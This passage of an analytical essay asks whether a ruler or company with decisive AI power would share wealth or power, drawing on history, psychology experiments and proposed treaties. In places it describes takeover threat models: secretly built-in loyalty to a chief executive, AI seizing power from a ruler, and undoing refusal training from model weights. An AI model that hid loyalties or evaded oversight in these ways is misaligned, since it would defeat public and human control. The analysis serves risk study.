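| Share the ruler keeps | Satisfaction lost if his wants are soon met | Satisfaction lost if it is proportional to resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.01 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.09 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 50 percent | 99.99 percent |

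Desires for food, health, comfort and most private pleasures are of the first kind. Wanting as many descendants as possible, or as many temples to one's god, is of the second kind. So is the aim of a total utilitarian, who would consider it a great loss to let others spend resources on anything but producing happiness. The desire for status is of neither kind. If the ruler cares about how much more he has than everyone else, making other people rich reduces his satisfaction even when he gives up nothing himself.

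Most people have aims of both kinds, and a ruler who had satisfied his private wants could use the rest of his resources for an aim that has no limit. He might also feel that he had done enough for others if a hundredth of all resources made everyone on Earth rich, and keep the other 99 percent. That would be extraordinarily generous by present standards, and Herd would count it as a success, but it would leave almost the whole future to one person's projects.

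The calculation covers only the resources a ruler would need to be kind. A ruler who enjoyed humiliating people would need just as few to do that, so the less resources constrain him, the more his conduct depends on what he wants.

### How rulers treat people they do not need

According to cousin_it, subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler had more absolute and less accountable power. His example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Herd attributes the difference to the rubber trade. Leopold's case cannot show which explanation is right, because in the Congo he had both more power over people and more to gain from abusing them.

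cousin_it then points to Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. Herd notes that the Americans wanted their land. Both examples therefore involve scarcity, and it is hard to find a historical case that doesn't.

cousin_it imagines a ruler so rich that he wants nothing other people have. Even then, he sees no reason for the ruler to favour existing humans, since the ruler could create new beings he liked better. A ruler who meant well might also force his religion or ideology on everyone, for example by trying to make gay people straight. Herd thinks most decent people would see that controlling what others think is wrong. But one risk he lists is a ruler who wants something strange or bad and never changes his mind.

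cousin_it also argues that if people were naturally good enough for Herd's theory, rich societies would not have so much easily preventable homelessness. Herd accepts that leaders usually take most of what there is. His answer is that even 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would make everyone richer than ever before. In reply, cousin_it argues that competition can use up any amount of resources, so a ruler who spent his on other people would lose to one who spent them on weapons. This is a strong objection if several rulers have powerful AI, but Herd's optimism is mainly about a single ruler with no rivals.

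They also disagree about whether the ruler would hear the truth. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. He cites the American government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its model. Herd expects superintelligent AI to flatter a ruler only if asked, and doubts that a strong-willed person would deliberately ask. But he concedes that leaders tend to avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions and might well ask for flattery. A ruler who did would be as badly informed as Khrushchev was, and his security would make the mistake harder for others to correct.

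### Comfort and status

One commenter doubts that comfort would improve anyone. People often make moral progress only because something in their lives has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves from it, and AI could give a ruler endless distractions. The commenter imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces only the difficulties he requests. The child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and it is unclear why an adult would do much better. The ruler might also ask the AI to alter his mind in some odd way before he ever asked for moral advice.

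Herd replied that the ruler's values would not have to change, because the average person's present values, backed by great power and intelligence, would already produce good results. This simplifies his case but largely gives up the claim that security purifies people. In the essay, he had argued that long reflection would matter more than a ruler's starting values. If those values have to be good enough by themselves, it matters much more who the ruler is.

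Another commenter pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed, though he thinks the fear of losing face is much milder than the fear of torture. The simplest way for a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want. The ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire him, which Herd thinks "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". Many people would consider that one of the worst things a ruler could do to them, so even if Herd's forecast is right, others may object to some of the futures he finds acceptable.

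*The Interrelations Between Social Class, Personal Relative Deprivation, and Prosociality* finds that people who resent having less than others like them are less willing to help, and that high social class does not protect them from this. A sole ruler would have nobody richer to envy, which supports Herd's case somewhat, but he could still resent someone who was better loved.

### Who would win the contest

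The person who gains decisive AI power will probably not be typical. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. He partly agrees with Herd, since he thinks such people often behave badly to get something and might behave better once they had secured power. But he also worries about sadism and revenge, which could motivate them even when they had nothing more to gain.

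Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful. He guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others, and points out that people also gain power by earning trust.

A hypothetical example shows how much the strength of this selection matters. Suppose one person in a hundred would use absolute power monstrously. If such people were ten times as likely as anyone else to win it, about 9 percent of winners would be monstrous, which is near the top of Herd's range. If they were fifty times as likely, about a third would be. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it probably depends on how the person gains power, since voters choose a president partly for qualities that would not help someone win a coup.

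Scruples could make it more likely that a ruthless person ends up with the power. Herd concedes that good people might decline to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. He expects their AI to persuade them that refusing would lead to disaster, if they trust its judgement. But a ruthless person would need no persuading, so anyone who hesitated might lose to one.

The holder would also have to win a contest for power before becoming secure. By Herd's own account, competition for power makes people worse, and the winner would take control straight after the fiercest competition in history. The Roman dictator Sulla gave up power only once most of his enemies were dead.

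### What psychology has found

Some of the best experiments on power support the pessimists. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers received. For every 5 units a leader gained by taking more, the followers lost 6. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, behaved more selfishly. Honest leaders were less selfish at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

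Selection cannot explain this result, because the leaders did not compete for the position. Fear of losing power cannot explain it either, because the followers had no say in the decision. But the leaders still wanted money, so Bendahan and colleagues removed only some of the causes Herd gives for bad behaviour.

Other experiments support Herd on the effect of threat. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) found that most leaders acted in their group's interest. But when their position was insecure, leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld useful information and excluded a highly skilled member. They stopped when their group was competing with a rival group. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a research review, reports that people who may lose a powerful position show an unhealthy cardiovascular response.

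The closest laboratory analogue to absolute power comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a version that varied the balance of power. Players offered less as recipients became weaker, but offered more again when recipients were completely powerless. This was apparently because they came to see the decision differently, and may have viewed a powerless recipient as someone in need of help rather than an opponent to beat.

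Two further studies suggest that people still give when nobody can force them to. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* finds that bargaining power accounted for 19 percent of the variation in offers but did not affect how much participants donated. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, people whose budget had doubled by luck gave about 37 percent of it to recipients who could not refuse, compared with about 27 percent when the budget had not changed. But earlier studies found that people give less when they feel entitled to what they have, and someone who had spent years building the winning AI would probably feel much more entitled than someone who had gained money by luck.

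Research on wealth and generosity is also mixed. Several well-known psychology experiments found that people of higher social class were less generous. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used much larger samples, some with more than 30,000 people, and mostly found the reverse. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* suggests that the results may conflict partly because the studies differed in country and in whether other people could see the gift. A ruler whom nobody could criticize might care less about being seen to give.

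None of these studies comes close to testing absolute power. The leaders controlled small sums and went back to ordinary life afterwards, and the experimenters could have stopped them at any time. The studies moderately support Herd's claim that threats make powerful people behave worse. They give almost no support to his claim that people improve the longer they hold secure power, and the behavior of the honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment is some evidence against it.

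### Wealth without power

Even if Herd is right so far, his argument shows mainly that a secure ruler would share wealth. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* similarly concludes that most people might end up well off even under an extreme dictatorship, because AI could produce so much. In the arrangement it describes, ordinary people could use AI, but only after a central authority had blocked the dangerous uses. People could then receive new medicines without gaining any control over the system that invented them.

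A ruler loses much more by giving away power than by giving away wealth. In the earlier example, giving up nine-tenths of all resources reduced the ruler's satisfaction by 0.09 percent. If he instead gave other people AI of their own, and this created a 1 percent chance that they would overthrow him and leave him with nothing, his expected satisfaction would fall by about 1 percent, roughly eleven times as much. A ruler might therefore give away most of the world's wealth and still refuse to share any power.

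Herd also thinks that people who already hold secure power are unlikely to commit themselves to a future path, because that would mean giving up freedom. He would prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, and would like that group to answer to the public, but he gives no reason why someone who already ruled alone would agree to either.

According to cousin_it, people need a say in government to protect them. He notes that famines killed many millions in India under British rule and stopped after independence. Herd is less impressed by democracy because he thinks most people have little real influence in it. But even a little influence can let people object when a ruler stops caring about them.

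A ruler who accepts Herd's argument even has a reason not to share power. If rulers behave well because nobody can threaten them, he can tell himself that keeping everyone else powerless is for their own good.

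## The case that the historical conditions would be missing

Herd expects a ruler who faces no threats to treat people well. Many other writers on AI expect nearly the opposite, arguing that rulers have shared power and wealth mostly because they needed other people, who could refuse to work, pay or fight. A holder of decisive AI power might need nobody, and most of the other conditions that led to sharing in the historical cases might disappear too.

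### What rulers have needed from other people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. The state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may be a stronger reason than elections. States set up public schools, for example, partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits.

Workers can stop a ruler's plans by refusing to carry them out. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that needing so many willing people limits how extreme a project can be. AI that did their jobs would remove this limit, because the work would continue even if they went on strike.

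Taxes give people leverage because a government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings loses revenue if it impoverishes them. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reports that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. If AI companies came to earn most of a country's income, they would probably pay most of its taxes, and the government would lose little revenue by letting schools decay.

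Soldiers can refuse to fire, or overthrow the ruler themselves. A coup may need very few troops (80,000 Hours mentions one in Dahomey, now Benin, that succeeded with 60 in 1967), but the rest of the army has to stand aside. Robots that obeyed one person would remove the need to win over anyone else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for people to disobey. Human soldiers have never been a very reliable check, though. The general who kept his troops out of the 1981 coup in Spain said he would have attacked parliament if the king had told him to.

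Officials can delay an order, apply it leniently or leak it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems a ruler can control would not build up power of their own or object on principle, so rulers would have good reason to prefer them to human officials. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI could enforce laws so thoroughly that people could no longer resist unjust ones through civil disobedience.

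A ruler also depends on people to tell him what is going on. Frightened people lie, as Khrushchev discovered, so even a dictator has some reason to tolerate honest critics. He could use AI that monitored every factory and read every message to learn about shortages and plots without their help. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

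AI that could prevent unrest would matter even if rulers have seldom conceded power in the way Acemoglu and Robinson describe. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. In many of Treisman's cases, protesters threw the ruler out. Preventing unrest would block both concessions made under threat and the overthrow of rulers by protesters.

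People would probably not lose their leverage all at once. If AI did every job except one, the people who did that job could stop everything, and 80,000 Hours accepts that tasks only humans can do might become very valuable for a time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models bargaining between humans and AI, and finds that an elite can stay better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs humans at all. Everyone else may need protection much earlier. The last people a ruler depended on might therefore be a few engineers and commanders, who could bargain for themselves and not for the public.

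### Whether the other conditions would survive

Ikenberry's theory assumes a leader that expects to decline. If the leader in the two-period example had a permanent lead and coercion did not reduce its payoff, it would get 140 by dominating and only 120 by accepting rules. The Kuomintang also agreed to elections only after several warnings that it was losing support.

Coercion would probably be much easier than it was for Truman, who could not have exploited the atomic monopoly without a general war. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used under different kinds of government, finds that a system need not be very accurate or advanced to strengthen the state's power to coerce. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because it moves easily across borders and nobody can punish it. This is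 plausible for AI that acts on its own or belongs to foreign rivals, but a ruler whose own AI was obedient and far ahead of the rest would have little to fear.

Truman had scruples about killing on a huge scale. Such scruples might survive, since better technology does not remove them, but they might not restrain a ruler who could disarm every opponent without bloodshed.

The United States also shared with its allies because it needed them against the Soviet Union, whereas decisive AI power would leave its holder with no serious rival. Hadshar adds that rivals have helped end oppressive regimes, as when other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. She worries that even several AI powers might not keep one another in check, because AI might let them make unbreakable agreements to divide the world among themselves.

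In Albertus's theory, autocrats carry out land reforms to make themselves safer. A holder of decisive AI power could take property from the rich and give it away, and no landlord could stop him. But if he faced no threat and needed no supporters, he would have to do it for other reasons.

Honour restrained Washington because he could not control the people who would judge him. A holder of decisive AI power could silence newspapers and foreign critics, and if his rule never ended, later generations would not be free to judge him either. He might choose to leave people free to criticize him, but that choice would itself be restraint, so fear of criticism cannot explain why he would start to restrain himself.

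Franco lost control of Spain's future because he died and had to trust an heir. 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI might keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely.

Cheap persuasion could make a ruler more confident of winning elections, so he might well allow them, but they might not decide much. Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. She imagines party insiders choosing candidates with the help of biased AI, and voters picking whoever offers the largest handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Competition between elites could make this kind of control harder. In *Polarization by Design* (2025), a model of elites who need majority support, cheaper persuasion leads a single elite to divide public opinion faster, but a second elite can reverse the effect.

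That leaves error, which contributed to most of the transitions Treisman studied. Good AI advice might prevent some mistakes, but a ruler can ignore advice, and a mistake brings him down only if somebody can take advantage of it. When Louis-Philippe refused to extend the vote, he lost his throne because the people of Paris could drive him out. A ruler with decisive AI power could still fall if he wrongly believed that his AI was obedient. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he might seize power and later lose it to the AI, which would not return it to the public.

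The last column of the table assumes that the holder's AI really is obedient and that its lead lasts.

| Condition | Case | Why it led to sharing | With decisive AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected decline | United States after 1945 | Rules could preserve advantages after the lead shrank | Missing |
| Costly coercion | American atomic monopoly | It discouraged an attack, though the offer to share failed | Mostly missing, though scruples might remain |
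| A rival threat | United States after 1945 | Washington needed allies | Missing |
| Somebody else pays | Land reform in Japan and Taiwan | The landlords bore the loss | Present, but with less reason to use it |
| An independent audience | George Washington | He could not control his reputation | Present only if the holder allows it |
| A successor with other aims | Spain | Franco could not control his heir | Missing if AI carries on the ruler's aims |
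| Confidence of winning elections | Taiwan from 1986 | The ruling party expected to keep governing | Present, but the elections might decide little |
| Error | Most of Treisman's transitions | Opponents could exploit the mistake | Mistakes would remain, but hardly anyone could exploit them |

### How large AI leads are now

Nobody has such a lead in 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long agreements to restrain AI could hold, assumes that a leading developer is four to eight months ahead of its follower, a range taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about a year to catch up. This is longer than the lead because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

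When the leader is six months ahead, the model implies that about four-fifths of the follower's initial speed comes from what it learns from the leader. Nobody has measured this share directly. If the estimate is roughly right, leads are short today largely because knowledge spreads, and a developer that kept its methods secret could stay ahead for much longer.

The language-model market is concentrated, but no single company controls it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. Dominating the world economy would be much harder than leading this market. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent. In its view, an actor trying to outgrow everyone else combined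 would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading.

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI began to speed up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, by Anthropic's figures, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They think the resulting productivity gains are still below the level needed for runaway progress, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

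They also cite estimates which imply that, once AI did all the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back. A six-month lead would then be worth about five years of progress at today's pace. Rivals might speed up too, but later, and in the meantime the leader could use its advantage against them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, but add that a shortage of computing power, slow training runs or the spread of technology could prevent it.

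Outsiders might not notice the change in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that progress could accelerate inside laboratories before it had much effect on the economy. The published evidence may therefore understate the leader's advantage.

Most of the historical conditions hold for now. AI developers have strong rivals and need engineers, chips and paying customers, and governments still rely on human soldiers and taxpayers. Expected decline is the least certain condition because it depends on what the leader believes. A developer that expects AI to improve itself may think its lead will soon be permanent and see no reason to share, even if its rivals are only months behind. General Groves made a similar mistake when he expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to last 20 years.

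*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why people could not correct the problem, since concentrated power alone does not establish it. One explanation is that those holding power would no longer depend on people, but this applies only once AI has replaced most of the people who could resist. Until then, a government could still break up a company or take control of its computers.

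### A state, a company or one person

Ikenberry's evidence is about a state, and Washington and Juan Carlos were individuals. None of the historical cases involves a company, although companies develop the most advanced AI today.

A democratic state that gained decisive AI power would at first still have courts, a legislature and rival parties, each with some say over how to use that power. Other countries would have much less protection, because they have no vote in its elections. The greatest danger to its own citizens would be a leader who took personal control. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might follow an illegal order that many human soldiers would refuse.

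A company would have to escape the control of a government with police and an army before it could impose its will on anyone. Companies have to sell their products, which spreads the benefits of AI but not control over it. If a company became powerful enough to escape, nobody outside it would have a vote in how it was run. Forethought worries most about a chief executive who replaces employees with AI loyal to him and orders it to secretly build the same loyalty into later systems, including those the military buys.

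Hadshar thinks that if people had to choose a world dictator, some would pick the American government because it represents voters and has stronger checks, while others would pick Google because they expect it to be more competent. The choice might not last, since either could end up under one person's control. That person would have nobody inside the organization to bargain with, so his character would matter far more than George Washington's did.

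If several people controlled the AI jointly, they would have to bargain with one another, which could preserve some restraint. This is a serious objection to treating the holder as a single mind. But the members would need to share power only with one another, and one of them might eventually push out the others. Forethought warns that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. Joint control would last only if each member kept something that the others could not take or replace.

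### What oil states suggest

States that live on oil income offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Drago and Laine use Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

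*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Oman seems to support Herd's view that a ruler who can afford to be generous may be generous without needing to be. But Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare programmes of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to threats of revolt. If they are right, the sultan funded welfare to protect himself from revolt, and a ruler with decisive AI power would not need that protection. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out that he also cared more about his people.

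Norway is better evidence that institutions can outlast the needs that produced them. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This may be part of a general pattern. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

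Still, Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and it needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. But a vote has force only if somebody will remove a leader who ignores the result, and until now soldiers and officials have done that.

AI developers could try to build a similar check into AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude. The constitution directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the rule worked, the company would not have fully obedient AI. But a company that can train a model to refuse can also train one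 without the rule, unless an outsider can stop it.

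## Whether sharing can be agreed before anyone is dominant

Nobody yet knows who, if anyone, will gain decisive AI power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this uncertainty gives rivals a reason to agree to share, since any of them might lose. The winner would no longer have that reason, so the rivals would need to make their agreement enforceable before anyone wins.

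### What each side gains from a deal

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would rather be sure of controlling 20 percent of all power and resources than have a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Whether this is true depends on how much the country values each additional share. If the value of a share is its square root, so that the first resources matter more than later ones, a sure 20 percent is worth 0.45 and a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.20.

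If value is proportional to the share, the deal and the gamble are both worth 0.20. A contender with unlimited aims, such as a total utilitarian, therefore has no reason of this kind to make the deal.

| | Value is the square root of the share | Value is proportional to the share |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 20 percent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| A 20 percent chance of everything | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After winning: keeping the promise and taking 20 percent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
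| After winning: breaking it and taking everything | 1 | 1 |

The same formula gives the smallest share each side would accept. In a contest between two, a side with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept any share above 4 percent, and the favourite, with an 80 percent chance, would want at least 64 percent. That leaves 32 percent to bargain over. But they have to agree about the odds. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance, each will demand 64 percent and no division can satisfy both. Overconfidence like General Groves's could therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

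Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a similar case with the United States and China. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one, and each country values every tenfold increase equally, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of gambling, which leaves 98 percent of the total to divide. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the amount left falls to 60 percent of the total, and at 99 percent it falls to 9 percent. Forethought concludes that both countries should settle early, even if one is already ahead, because the weaker can offer the stronger a larger share for not waiting.

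These gains are so large partly because the example assumes that the loser would lose nearly everything and that governments fear this accordingly. A government that doubts anyone will gain decisive AI power has much less to insure against.

It is also unclear what the stronger side would have to offer. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that money and access to American AI models may not be enough to persuade China to stop developing its own most advanced systems. The United States could withdraw both once China had given up its means of replacing them. China might insist on a share of power, such as a say in how the United States used its best systems.

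MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply the argument within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer which people AI would empower, those people will have more reason to resist limits. AI researchers could form a union while companies still need them, and refuse to work for any company that crossed certain lines.

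Early deals could also be foolish. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were poor and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. Forethought fears that people might sign away a share of the future in the same way. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Forethought and finm's summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to apply them fairly. This would avoid some bad terms, but it would give the winner more room to interpret the deal in its own favour.

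### How reliable the promise must be

In the square-root example, the winner gets 1 by breaking its promise and 0.45 by keeping it. If the others could punish it by taking everything it had, it would keep the promise only if it thought the punishment had more than about a 55 percent chance of succeeding. An actor with decisive AI power could make sure the punishment failed. An enforceable deal therefore has to stop anyone from becoming that powerful, or put the means of enforcement outside the winner's control before the contest ends.

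Forethought points out that a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse, which is clearly true if a contender gives up nothing for it. In the example, a deal with only a one-in-ten chance of holding is worth about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 without a deal.

But if the contender slows its own AI programme in return, and this cuts its chance of winning from 20 percent to 5 percent, it needs the deal to hold at least 38 percent of the time. An unreliable promise is therefore most dangerous to those who give something up for it. The Soviet Union feared this when Baruch asked it to reveal its uranium first.

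### Treaties and gradual steps

One of Forethought's proposals is for two powers to grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to ignore the other. Each would watch for small violations and retaliate. The Cold War treaties on nuclear arsenals worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also limited defences, so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. The approach works only if no single violation is decisive and neither side can hide its violations. Forethought concedes that a country might build the most important technologies in secret.

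Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why inspecting AI would be difficult. To reassure its rivals completely, the United States would have to show that its known AI systems could not or would not help attack them, and that it had no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking a large share of the country's computing power. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date, because anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests.

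*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps. China could halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States broke its word. That would make the first move safer, but a halted programme falls further behind each month, so in a fast race restarting might soon be of little use.

A treaty could also cover only the next 20 years or so, with talks on a new one before it expired. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whichever country was stronger when the treaty expired would get better terms, so both might race to be that country as the date approached.

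### AI that enforces the agreement

Each side could also put AI in charge of carrying out the deal, even against the wishes of the AI's owner. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders had been killed. Unlike Dead Hand, AI could impose a small penalty for a small violation. A country could also install AI that would damage the country's own assets if the country cheated.

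Such AI would not be fully obedient, so a leader who installed it would be handing over real power.

The two countries could instead build a joint, AI-run military force bound to enforce the deal. In the past, a force strong enough to police great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes both sides could check a jointly designed AI and make it hard to tamper with.

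OscarD, another commenter on the summary by Forethought and finm, would go further and have the two countries build a single superintelligence, with each having a share of influence. He worries that two camps might threaten each other or waste resources competing in space. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

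All these schemes except Dickens's need AI whose behaviour both sides can predict and verify. Patell and Guest note that nobody can yet make AI refuse requests reliably. The guarantee would also have to hold as AI helped design its successors, and a method for preserving good principles across generations of AI could preserve bad ones too.

Timing is also a problem, because the parties need a trustworthy enforcer before anyone is dominant, but AI good enough to enforce a deal may arrive only shortly before someone is. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that a deal between great powers could work, but admits that the people in charge may find the best enforcement methods too strange and untested.

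### Restraint that rivals can see

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". A rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, so reassuring rivals would also protect the United States. This aim is more modest than sharing, because the rivals would survive but would not necessarily get a share of anything.

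Two things make such assurances hard to believe. The gains from domination could make any penalty that is severe today seem trivial. The people in charge, or their intentions, could also change as domination became possible.

The usual ways for a state to show good intentions would therefore work badly. If the United States spent a huge sum to prove that it was peaceful, its rivals would learn nothing about its intentions, because an aggressive government would spend the money too if doing so might buy it time to gain decisive power and use that power. Rivals would learn little more from a public promise, since a state that no longer needed other countries would hardly mind their disapproval.

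Patell and Guest see more promise in losses that a state can avoid by keeping its word. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. This threat would deter an attack only if the chips were a large part of American power. The United States might also try to seize the chips while it attacked, although striking two targets at once would be harder. This is one of the few proposals that would hand over power, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

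They also suggest easier measures, such as training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, promoting officials with a record of restraint and strengthening Congress's control over the use of force. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required presidents to consult Congress about "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might fall outside that definition, because it could take much less than a week and involve no soldiers.

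None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think that several together might prevent a war, because rivals would not need to be certain. A rival might doubt that the United States could ever gain decisive AI power, or expect to catch up within a few years. This is a reasonable argument about avoiding war, but it gives much less support to the hope that a winner would share, because it relies on doubts that would disappear if the United States did become dominant. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that the ordinary tools for making promises credible may stop working once a leader can break its promises with little harm to itself.

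### What AI developers have promised

AI companies have already made promises about what they would do if they became extremely successful. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to building human-level AI first, if that project shared its values and cared about safety. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does. Keeping the promise would make the race less dangerous, but it could also concentrate power by putting two leading groups behind one project.

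In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of them.

OpenAI weakened its promise most for the case the caps were meant for, in which the company becomes overwhelmingly rich. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $2 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would now get $260 billion from its shares. If the company paid out $100 trillion, the nonprofit would get $26 trillion instead of $98 trillion. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the company's value rises steeply,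 which would narrow the gap.

OpenAI had originally also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the change. OpenAI kept its promise better where an outsider could enforce it. But the nonprofit's control had already proved weak in practice. When its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

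The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on the same reasoning as MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of world output. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so companies should be most willing to make it early. No leading developer is known to have signed one. Even if one did, it would share money but not control, and everyone else would need courts that could still make it pay.

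Anthropic made a different kind of promise in 2023, when it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its next models. It removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The promise was hard to keep because Anthropic's position was insecure, since a company that stops alone may lose the race. A promise to share would instead become hard to keep once the company had won. The pledge also required only caution, so Anthropic could have kept it fully without giving anyone else a say in what it built.

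### The offers of September 2026

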